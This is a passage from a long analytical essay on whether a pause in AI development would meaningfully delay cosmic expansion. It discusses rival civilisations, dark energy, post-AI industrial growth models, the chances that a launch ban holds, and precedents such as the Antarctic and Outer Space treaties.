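Barnett's doubts about the far future make this comparison harder. Someone who agrees with him that AI systems could settle space without us can't simply treat a lower risk of human extinction as a lower risk of losing everything. A pause might still improve the values of whoever settled space, and a tiny improvement would outweigh the delay. Someone with no idea whether a pause would make the distant future better or worse might treat the two possibilities as cancelling out, leaving the delay as the only predictable effect. But the delay loses only 3.6 parts in 10 billion, so the possibilities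 would have to cancel almost perfectly for it to be the deciding factor.

### Rival civilisations

Ord's table applies only if nobody else is settling the same galaxies. A rival could greatly increase the loss from a late start. Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017) models two civilisations that spread at the same speed, each keeping whatever it reaches first. The one that starts later sees the other, far away, just beginning to expand. The light took a long time to arrive, so the rival is already much larger than it looks.

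By Olson's formula, if a latecomer and its rival are 3 billion light years apart and both travel at half light speed, the latecomer ends up with about 35 per cent of the volume it would have had alone. At 90 per cent of light speed, it ends up with about 6 per cent. Faster ships help the latecomer only up to a point, after which they help the rival more. Two rivals at that distance, at right angles in the sky, would completely surround the latecomer if everyone travelled faster than about 76 per cent of light speed. The rival's distance matters surprisingly little. Over a wide range of speeds, the latecomer's final volume differs by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light years away.

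A head start of billions of years is therefore decisive, but a delay of two years lets the rival take only those places that both civilisations would otherwise have reached within about two years of each other. By Olson's formula, each year of delay reduces the latecomer's final volume by about one part in 2 billion at half light speed, and by about one part in 320 million at 90 per cent. A civilisation with no rival would lose about one part in 5.5 billion. The latecomer loses a larger fraction mainly because its final volume is smaller, since the volume lost each year is about the same with or without a rival. Even at 90 per cent of light speed, a delay of 1.8 years would reduce the latecomer's final volume by less than six parts in a billion.

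Nobody knows whether there are any rival expanding civilisations, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "grabby aliens". Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, start from a range of 110 orders of magnitude for how often civilisations like ours appear, and treat each as equally plausible. At the low end of that range, we would probably never meet another civilisation.

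Astronomers have not found an expanding civilisation, but that is only partly reassuring. Ord calculates that one spreading at half the speed of light would have covered half the distance to Earth by the time we could first see it, and we would have even less warning of a faster one. But a two-year delay would lose us the Milky Way only if a civilisation that had been travelling for perhaps billions of years arrived during those two years.

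### First claims on the nearest stars

A short delay could matter much more in a race between groups of humans. Sandberg assumes that whoever claims a star system will keep it. A civilisation able to turn matter into energy could threaten to waste the system's resources rather than surrender them, so an invader who wanted them would have nothing to gain. Kennedy (2013) similarly argues that only the first to arrive can be sure of a return on their investment.

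If one country sends a spacecraft to Proxima at a fifth of light speed and another sends one 1.8 years later, the second would have to travel at about 22 per cent of light speed to arrive first. On a journey of a billion light years, it would need to go only about two centimetres per second faster than the first. A small head start would therefore matter most for the nearest stars.

An AI pause that applied to only some countries could change who owned the stars without changing when anyone reached them. That would matter greatly to the countries involved, but it would matter to someone who counts all future lives equally only if some owners would use the stars worse than others.

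Competition also weakens the case for waiting for faster ships. Sandberg thinks rational groups would usually wait until their technology had matured, but then the group with the most resources would win by sending faster probes to every target, so weaker groups would have a reason to launch early and in secret. A pause that applied to everyone would not by itself give any group a head start.

### If dark energy is changing

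Ord's percentages depend on dark energy staying constant as space expands. Physicists describe dark energy with a number called *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. If dark energy is constant, *w* is −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10 per cent of −1.

In 2024 and 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported hints that dark energy has been weakening. The evidence fell short of the certainty physicists require for a discovery.

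If *w* settled between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate, and Ord expects roughly the same picture, with a limited number of galaxies within reach. If it rose above −1/3, the expansion would stop accelerating, and light could eventually reach galaxies at any distance. A late start would then put no galaxy permanently out of reach. Ord warns that this might not give a civilisation unlimited resources, because most matter might decay before the civilisation reached it, or other civilisations might get there first.

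Delay would be more serious if *w* were below −1, because the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms in what physicists call the Big Rip. Ord says a civilisation in such a universe might have much less time, and therefore reason to be less patient. A year would probably still be a small share of the time left. If *w* were −1.1, a standard approximation puts the Big Rip about 115 billion years away.

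### People alive now

Some moral views count only, or mainly, the interests of people who already exist. On these views, delaying expansion to the stars does almost no harm, because people alive now could hardly run out of energy within the solar system. The Sun's output could supply each of eight billion people with roughly 4,000 times the power that Ord says all of humanity controls today.

These views can still give strong reasons against an AI pause, because a pause would delay the medicine and prosperity on which Barnett rests his case. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die each day. That comes to about 124 million deaths over two years. Advanced AI could not prevent all of them and would take time to prevent any, but preventing even a small fraction would matter more to the people affected than five distant galaxies.

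Bostrom's simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore lengthen people's expected lives unless it had more than about a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised average remaining life to only 60 years, and life was no better than before, it would be worth building only if the risk was below one in three.

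Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, so waiting has a benefit. When the initial risk is low, going ahead at once is best in his model, unless safety research is moving so fast that waiting a couple of months would help. When the risk is higher, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Going ahead early is also best when safety research is very slow, since waiting would gain little, unless the risk is so extreme that it is best never to build superintelligence. The best delay is longer if future years of life count for less, or if a medical breakthrough that did not need advanced AI meant that fewer people would die while waiting.

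In many of these cases, he recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. Such a pause could still delay the first starship, because an AI that developers were holding back could not build one. If only people now alive count, though, the reason to keep the pause short would be that people are dying of diseases the AI might cure.

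## How fast industry would grow with and without advanced AI

During an AI pause, companies would keep building factories and power stations. If a starship can leave only once industry reaches a certain size, advanced AI would have less left to build when it arrived, so the launch would be delayed by less than the length of the pause. How much less depends on how fast industry grows before and after advanced AI arrives.

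### What ordinary growth saves

Suppose a launch needs industry to be *N* times its present size. Industry grows at a rate *g*₀ until advanced AI arrives, *A* years from now, and at a higher rate *g*₁ after that. If *T* is the number of years until the launch, then

ln *N* = *g*₀*A* + *g*₁(*T* − *A*)

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (ln *N*)/*g*₁ + *A*(1 − *g*₀/*g*₁)

Each year that a pause adds to *A* therefore delays the launch by 1 − *g*₀/*g*₁ years. This is the earlier formula 1 − 1/*k*, with *k* = *g*₁/*g*₀. The growth rates are continuous, so growth of 2.5 per cent a year is a rate of 0.0247, and doubling every year is 0.693.

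If industry grows by 2.5 per cent a year during a ten-year pause, it ends up 28 per cent larger. An economy with advanced AI that grew by 30 per cent a year would grow by the same amount in about eleven months. The pause therefore delays the launch by about nine years and one month, a pass-through of 0.91. Ordinary growth would offset half of a pause only if it were half as fast as growth with advanced AI.

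The pass-through does not depend on how large an industry the launch needs (*N*), unless ordinary growth reaches that size before advanced AI arrives.

### The energy for a launch

Armstrong and Sandberg's largest launch would use about 8 × 10^30 joules, the Sun's total output for six hours. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, a 2026 post, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the world's present power use at 18 terawatts, which is about 5.7 × 10^20 joules a year. The launch would therefore need roughly 14 billion times as much energy as the world now uses in a year. If energy use grew by 2.5 per cent a year, annual use would reach that level in about 950 years.

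The first launch needs far less. The single fusion probe described earlier would take 1.8 × 10^21 joules, about three years of today's world energy use. If people were willing to devote a tenth of one year's energy to it, the economy would have to use about 32 times as much energy as it does now. Reaching that level would take 140 years at 2.5 per cent annual growth.

The table gives the time to reach each size from today's, and the pass-through for three rates of growth during the pause.

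| Growth with advanced AI | Years to the first launch | Years to the largest launch | Pass-through, 2.5% growth in the pause | Pass-through, 5% growth in the pause | Pass-through, 10% growth in the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 36 | 245 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 30% a year | 13 | 89 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Doubling every year | 5 | 34 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Once growth with advanced AI is fast, further increases hardly change the pass-through. Going from yearly to monthly doubling raises it only from 0.96 to more than 0.99. The pass-through depends much more on whether advanced AI would raise growth to 10 or 30 per cent, and on how fast the economy would grow during the pause.

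The formula applies only if the size of industry limits how soon the launch can happen. Three years of world energy is a lot, but a rich enough group of countries could spread the energy use over decades. In that case industry might already be large enough when advanced AI arrived, and the launch date would depend on how soon someone designed the replicator. Ordinary economic growth would then save no time.

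### Growth during a pause

At 2.5 per cent a year, the economy doubles about every 28 years, which is close to its recent pace. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, the one that ended in 1900 took 40, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still when he wrote. If growth during a pause somehow returned to the rate of the fastest doubling, nearly 5 per cent a year, and growth after advanced AI were 30 per cent, the pass-through would be 0.82.

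Existing AI might raise growth during a pause. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much growth the world would lose if developers stopped training new frontier models, and reports having seen no great analysis of the question. According to the post, companies could still adapt existing models to particular jobs, improve the software around them, run data centres more efficiently and reorganise their work to suit AI.

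These changes could matter a great deal if they included robots. A company does not need a more capable language model to train a robot for one warehouse, so robots could take over some manual work during a pause. But a pause that restricted chips would also slow robot training, because developers generate some of the training data in simulations that need a lot of computing.

Industry would grow fastest under a plan like the one in *Introducing Plan A*, which postpones superintelligence but lets expert-level AI keep working. Halting AI at today's level would leave far more of the work to people.

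### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most detailed case that industry would grow quickly after advanced AI. Binder argues that industry grows slowly today because nobody can manufacture workers. A company that doubled its factories would have no one to staff the new ones, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If AI and robots could do the work, people could put nearly everything the economy produced into making more machines, including robots.

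Binder estimates how fast industry could grow using input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and in 1945 used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

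Using 2017 tables covering about 400 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. He measures output in tonnes and kilowatt-hours rather than GDP because prices would change too much for GDP to mean anything.

Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a humanoid robot would cost $30,000 if made at the volumes of a car factory. Working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour, it would earn back its price in about six weeks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he finds that with equipment used as it is now, free labour would allow growth at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, and labour from robots and computers would allow 0.56. Even if robots and computers cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy would double in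 just over two years.

People would want to consume some of the output. If they reinvested half, Binder's economy would double every 20 months, which gives a pass-through of 0.94 when ordinary growth is 2.5 per cent. His central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* is that better production methods would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, partly by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

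Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling agrees with earlier work that also assumed full automation, including a 2025 study of the "industrial explosion" by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. The result depends more on that assumption than on any other, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. Moorhouse interviewed Binder for the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who posted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did very little to show how likely it was.

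### The slow start

Today's economy could not start doubling every year as soon as advanced AI arrived, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder works out the fastest way to change this without lowering anyone's living standards. Energy is the slowest essential sector to expand, and he considers it the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy production could not double within the first two years. Allowing for construction time and some growth in consumption, he expects the first doubling to take about four or five years and the second roughly half as long.

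This makes it unclear which growth rate belongs in the formula. If energy takes 4.3 years to double, it grows by about 17 per cent a year, which gives a pass-through of 0.85. But growth in Binder's model starts slowly because the economy has the wrong mix of industries, not because it is small. An economy that grew by 28 per cent during a pause but kept the same mix would still have to go through the whole shift to the right one. It would save time only later, when growth was faster, so the pass-through would be about 0.95.

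A pause would save more time if companies used it to build more machine-tool plants and power stations. In Binder's central case, energy supply reaches eight times its present level after 7.7 years, about four years later than if it had grown at the maximum rate from the start. With factories running day and night, the difference is about two years. Building these plants and power stations during a pause could therefore save up to two to four years, but only once, however long the pause lasted. Binder thinks the economy will probably have moved some way in this direction before advanced AI arrives, but his argument suggests that companies wouldn't make the full shift, because factories without workers earn nothing.

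A launch might not have to wait for the whole economy to change. Binder also considers a separate sector of automated factories that reinvests everything it makes, while investors put in a fixed share of the ordinary economy's output every year. If the sector grows at a rate *λ* and receives an amount *I* each year, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*I*/*λ*)(e^(*λt*) − 1)

The exponential term soon dominates, so the size of the investment matters little. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put in about 13 per cent of GDP, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent.

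Ordinary growth during a ten-year pause would raise the amount investors could put in each year by 28 per cent. At *λ* = 0.56, this would bring the automated sector to any given size about five months sooner. If the factories started from a seed of fixed size, such as Armstrong and Sandberg's one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, the ordinary economy's growth would save no time, and the pass-through would be 1.

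### Why growth might stay slow

Most economists expect much less from AI. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade. If advanced AI raised growth by only that much, from 2.5 to 2.6 per cent a year, the pass-through would be about 0.04, and a ten-year pause would delay the launch by less than five months.

Binder objects that such estimates more or less freeze AI at its 2023 abilities. Such AI would not meet the definition of advanced AI, so the estimates are better evidence about growth during a pause than about growth afterwards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a normal technology whose economic effects will take decades, because companies and institutions change slowly even when an invention works.

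History gives them some support. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about whether AI will bring explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that AI able to do most work would be transformative. But he points out that earlier transformative technologies did not make growth explode, and that economists don't usually credit the fastest growth on record, such as that of the Asian "tiger" economies, to a sudden increase in the supply of intelligence. These precedents are weaker evidence about a technology that replaces nearly all workers, which no earlier one did.

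If companies took ten years to start using advanced AI but then grew quickly, the launch would be later but the pass-through would stay high. If slow adoption instead held growth to 10 per cent a year until the ship was built, the pass-through would fall to 0.74. Binder expects the first case, comparing the spread of AI workers to the arrival of skilled immigrants, who can start work without their employers having to redesign everything.

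Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is somewhat less than the 32-fold growth in the first-launch example. He thinks people would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

Readers of Binder's series named other possible bottlenecks. One had thought the main difficulty might be doubling production of the most advanced computer chips every year, because the industry is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital needed in the economy he describes, but he conceded that the problem might not be visible in the tables because chips are grouped into a larger sector. Another reader calculated that extracting today's output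 of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but electronics depend on gold.

A third reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Someone replied that governments could use any amount of output for an arms race or for remaking the world to fit an ideology. Building a starship would only require the group that wants to launch it to keep reinvesting.

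Regulators could also slow growth by refusing permits for power stations or robot factories. Binder thinks they would slow it but doubts they could stop it, because any country that allowed robots would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. The same competitive pressure makes a pause hard to keep. Countries that could agree to pause AI for a decade might also be able to agree to limit how fast automated industry grew afterwards, and a strict limit would reduce the pass-through.

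### Whether AI would speed up its own improvement

Binder's yearly doubling needs no new inventions. Other economists have modelled what happens if AI also does research, including on AI itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, but each further improvement takes more work because the easy discoveries are made first.

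Progress speeds up by itself if making algorithms 1 per cent better leads to new improvements arriving more than 1 per cent faster. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the first coding agents appeared. They see evidence that it has been rising and do not rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon, but they warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

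Even if AI crossed the threshold, factories might not grow any faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. AI's narrow abilities might improve quickly while its broad ones improve slowly. Research might also run short of people, data or computing power for experiments. If AI never crossed the threshold, the economy Binder describes could still double every year, provided that AI had become good enough to replace workers.

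*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other kinds of research, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the model must break down before then, but it still clearly points to rapidly accelerating growth. If growth became that fast, ordinary growth before advanced AI would save almost no time later.

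Ord argues that growth of this kind is harder to reach than such models suggest. He emphasises that each trip around the feedback loop takes time. AI could improve faster than exponentially and still never approach a singularity. In industry, each trip includes building a factory, and a factory that takes six months to build cannot help build another until those six months have passed.

### Limits on Earth

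Industry on Earth could not supply enough power for a launch that needs much more energy than the first one. According to the mineral estimates in Part 4 of Binder's series, covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times today's use. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in less than nine years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth about nine times higher, at 3,000 times today's energy use, and estimates that collectors in space could supply a billion times more than that.

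Other energy sources would not remove the limit, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fusion or fission plants supplying 6,000 terawatts would add about 12 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly three times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Industrial growth would use up some materials sooner than others. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. His solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, less than six times today's power use. Seawater contains more iodine, and he thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts, while copper would last until panels covered most of the land. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its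 cost would slow growth very little.

Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth more. By Binder's figures, an economy running on solar power built with today's methods would double in about 17 months, compared with seven months for the same economy on fossil fuels. The solar economy's power stations would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, longer than any other sector he lists. He thinks thin, short-lived panels could eventually take only about ten days to generate the energy used to make them, and that the energy system could then double within weeks.

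The example first launch needs about 570 terawatts, well below the limit on Earth, but Armstrong and Sandberg's largest launch needs energy from space. If industry had to stop growing at 330 times its present size until people built collectors elsewhere, the wait would be longer. A pause would not change the size at which growth stopped, so it would still delay the launch by roughly the same amount, unless people used the pause to start building in space.

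### What measurements would show

Electricity supply is the best measure to watch, because Binder's model clearly predicts that it would double within about five years of full automation, growing by around 15 per cent a year. If advanced AI arrived and electricity supply still grew by less than 10 per cent a year for a decade, the sceptics would be right about the speed of growth, and ordinary growth during a pause would have made up for a quarter or more of the delay. World figures would be more useful than one country's, which could mislead if that country bought its machinery from others.

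Denain and Rivière (2026) collected figures on robot production for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, they used wartime increases in production to estimate how quickly robot output might double if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Doubling time after a surge in demand |
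|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | no separate estimate |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 10–16 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 10–16 months |

The figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable, though it looks the most impressive. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity rather than useful work. Robotic arms have worked in factories for decades, so a drop in their doubling time from eight years to less than 16 months would be much stronger evidence that industry was speeding up.

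Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion. On that assumption, a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. The supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, currently limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. In Binder's model, the economy has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. The estimates are close enough that records of new factories and reducer output could show which is more accurate.

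Denain and Rivière's wartime figures also show how much effort fast growth takes. Annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War, when the government could order car factories to make weapons. Even with government money, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing. A peacetime surge would lack such orders, though the profits from replacing manual workers might be larger than those from any wartime contract.

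Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, computing and data, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. These figures would show whether the estimated 9 per cent gain is approaching the 15 per cent threshold.

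## Whether an agreement not to launch would hold

If governments agreed in advance on a date for the first launch, it could wait until then however fast industry grew. A ten-year AI pause would then fit within the wait and cause no delay, provided that nobody launched early. But a single craft launched in breach of the agreement would start cosmic expansion, so the start date would again depend on how soon someone could build one.

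### One launch is enough

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, observes that everyone involved must agree to stay at home, but one isolated decision to launch a single fast, self-replicating craft is enough to start expansion. He adds that the craft would require almost no resources compared with what it could reach, because it would build everything else on the way. More resources also help with nearly any goal, so a group would not have to be greedy to want to leave, and a religious movement might have as good a reason as an army.

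An agreement not to launch is less likely to hold as more groups become able to launch. If one group has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in any year, the probability that it lasts fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. With ten such groups acting independently, the probability falls to 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent. To bring it back to 61 per cent, each group's annual chance of breaking the agreement would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

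An AI pause also delays expansion more if a launch ban might fail. In the earlier invented example, governments forbid launches until 2115, and a craft is ready in 2065, or in 2075 after a ten-year pause. If the ban always holds, the pause does not change the start date. If someone might break the ban in any year once a craft exists, the pause removes ten of the fifty years in which that could happen, so the expected start date is later.

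| Chance each year that someone breaks the ban | Chance that the ban lasts from 2065 to 2115 | Average delay from a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.4 years |
| 1% | 61% | 3.6 years |
| 5% | 8% | 9.0 years |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.9 years |

For a short pause, pass-through under a calendar ban is the probability that someone would have broken the ban before it ended. The table uses the same chance of a breach for every year. In practice that chance would probably rise as craft became cheaper, so the early years of a ban would be the safest.

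### What a group would win by leaving first

Whoever reaches a star first may be able to keep it, so a group might break the agreement to claim the nearest ones. How many it could claim depends on how quickly a richer rival could overtake it.

Sandberg considers groups that can turn matter entirely into energy. If a group makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes leave at *c*√(1 − *f*²). A group that makes half of its resources into probes can therefore launch them at 87 per cent of light speed. A rival with twice the resources could make identical probes from a quarter of its resources and send them to the same stars at 97 per cent of light speed.

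The rival's probes would gain about six weeks for every light year they travelled. The poorer group would need a head start of six months to reach Proxima first, but twelve years for a star 100 light years away. With a secret head start of ten years, it could be first to every star within about 82 light years. If stars are as common throughout that region as they are close to the Sun, that is about 4,000 star systems, out of at least ten billion in the galaxy.

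A head start would be worth less with slower ships, because faster ships launched later could overtake them. Even on a trip to Proxima, the nearest star to the Sun, a ship travelling at a fifth of light speed would arrive before one that left ten years earlier at a tenth of light speed.

A poorer group could also give up most of its targets and use the energy to send a few probes faster. Sandberg points out that a richer rival who knew about this could do the same and still win, though it might miss some other targets at first. The weaker side would therefore gain a lot from secrecy. Dust and radiation limit how fast any probe can safely go, and once both sides reach that limit, extra resources no longer make probes faster. Launching first then becomes more tempting. Sandberg expects that some groups might even send probes that would probably fail, in the hope that one got through.

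As an earlier example showed, a group that settles nearby stars first can use their resources to overtake a richer group on a longer journey. Sandberg calls letting this happen a major strategic mistake, since the richer group could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars. But to prevent it, the richer group would have to launch early too. A few thousand star systems are a tiny share of the reachable universe but vastly more than any government has ever controlled, so a government might not want a rival to own them.

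### What could keep rivals at home

Sandberg expects rational rivals to wait for technological maturity, based on what the richer group would choose. That group would be irrational to launch early unless it expected better technology to add less speed than its resources already gave it. Weaker groups would still have a reason to leave in secret. Even if everyone waited, the wait would offset little of the delay from an AI pause, because the pause would delay maturity too.

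Heavy craft would be difficult to launch secretly. With a 500-tonne replicator and fission brakes, a craft leaving at 5 per cent of light speed would weigh about 1,750 tonnes. Launching it would take about eight months of the world's present energy use if the launcher wasted half its power. Nobody could hide a project that size on Earth. With a 30-gram replicator, the craft could weigh as little as 105 grams by the same calculation, and a large power station could supply the energy in less than seven hours. A real engine would add weight, but the gap between the two cases is so large that other governments might easily spot the first generation of starships and miss later ones.

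Building slowly would also help hide a project. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one country might gradually and secretly expand its existing mines and factories in space until its lead was too large for others to close.

Whoever sends an uncrewed craft usually stays behind, where others can punish them. A government that broke the agreement would still have its cities, trade and bank accounts on Earth during the decades its craft was in flight. Sandberg warns that distance eventually makes any agreement impossible to enforce. Forethought's researchers cite an observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. Signals cross the solar system in hours, so governments could enforce a rule here that they couldn't enforce among the stars. Punishment would not deter people who planned to travel with the craft, or who didn't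 care what happened to them afterwards.

Countries could also agree in advance how to divide the stars, so that those who waited lost nothing. This is easiest while nobody knows who will be ahead, because a country that had already won a race to superintelligence would have little reason to share. Before then, two countries that each feared losing might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of everything to a one-in-five chance of having it all.

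The space supplement to *AI 2040* explores such a division, and a critical post, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, describes parts of it. One idea in the supplement is to hand out 10 per cent of cosmic resources now, another 10 per cent in a century and another 10 per cent in a millennium. The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the shares, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic thinks the scenario's own ending encourages such competition, because people can sell their claims, so wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent ownership of galaxies.

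The critic would prefer shares that nobody can sell, or a division by distance in which people would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and each further shell of 1,000 light years later. One reader objected that people could win the later rounds by copying themselves. The critic replied that the rules could count copies as one person.

Dividing star systems in advance reduces what a group gains by cheating, but some incentive to cheat remains. If Sandberg is right that whoever holds a star system can destroy its resources rather than surrender them, a latecomer with a valid claim could not collect its share. The agreement would have to stop other groups' craft from settling in the systems it claims.

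### Treaties and programmes that show restraint

No government has promised not to launch starships, so the closest precedents are cases where countries could have done something but agreed, or simply chose, not to.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the treaty froze those claims without requiring anyone to give them up. It also banned military bases and allowed members to inspect each other's stations. In 1991, the members agreed to ban mining as well. The treaty has held for more than sixty years, and it is the best precedent for an agreement that doesn't penalize waiting. But mining through thick ice would have been expensive, so nobody had much to gain by breaking it.

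The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped Project Orion, a spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs, though that was not its main purpose. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to explode nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water or in space. This made it illegal to fly Orion, and the project ended in 1965. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Even so, no country has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962. The signatories gave up little, because they could still test underground and no government badly needed Orion.

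The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and no government has claimed any on the Moon or another planet. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) examines how existing law would apply to missions to other stars, and notes that the treaty limits states' territorial expansion and requires them to oversee private missions. But the treaty doesn't forbid launching missions to other stars, and a member can withdraw with a year's notice.

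Several writers doubt that the treaty can cope with present activity in space. Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that this activity is outpacing the rules and that cooperation has withered since the first space race. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue that Cold War space institutions no longer serve their purposes effectively. These criticisms mostly concern satellites, weapons and commerce near Earth, where countries already have something to gain, so the ban on territorial claims may not yet have faced a hard test.

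The Moon Agreement of 1979 called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and required members to set up an international system for managing them once mining became feasible. Fewer than twenty countries have ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia joined and later withdrew. Governments refused to limit their future gains even though mining was decades away. This weakens MacAskill's hope that a treaty clause on interstellar travel would meet little resistance today, although the Moon's resources are much closer than another star's.

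The end of the Moon landings shows that restraint doesn't always need a treaty. American astronauts last landed in December 1972, although NASA had rockets left over from cancelled landings. Nobody had promised to stop, but the United States had won the race, and further landings cost too much for what they returned. Artemis II, the first crewed mission to the Moon since Apollo, flew around it and splashed down on April 10, 2026, according to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*. Weeks earlier, NASA had announced a $20 billion initiative to return astronauts to the surface. Steer (2026), in *Today's space race could turn fatal*, sees the mission's importance as mainly geopolitical. A lack of interest kept people off the Moon for half a century, but renewed rivalry could bring them back within a few years.

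The agreements that lasted required little, and the one that required countries to share future wealth attracted few members. A ban on interstellar launches would probably be easy to keep while nobody could build a starship, and hardest to keep once someone could use a cheap one to claim thousands of star systems.

### Proposals for interstellar launches

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would restrict departures themselves. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, calls for a ban until humanity knows how to govern a galaxy. He thinks some future technologies could destroy a civilisation of any size, and that one of many independent star systems would eventually use such a technology. His argument resembles Olson's in that one reckless group would be enough.

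JordanStone would require a system of government that nobody could overthrow or avoid, that knew every route to such a disaster and that could block them all. He remarks that these conditions more or less describe God, and concludes that humanity might need at least a superintelligence before leaving the solar system. He also warns that interstellar missions might come before a superintelligence people could trust, so governments might have to actively prevent them. He cites forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus that put the median date for an interstellar mission at 2248, with a one-in-four chance by 2116.

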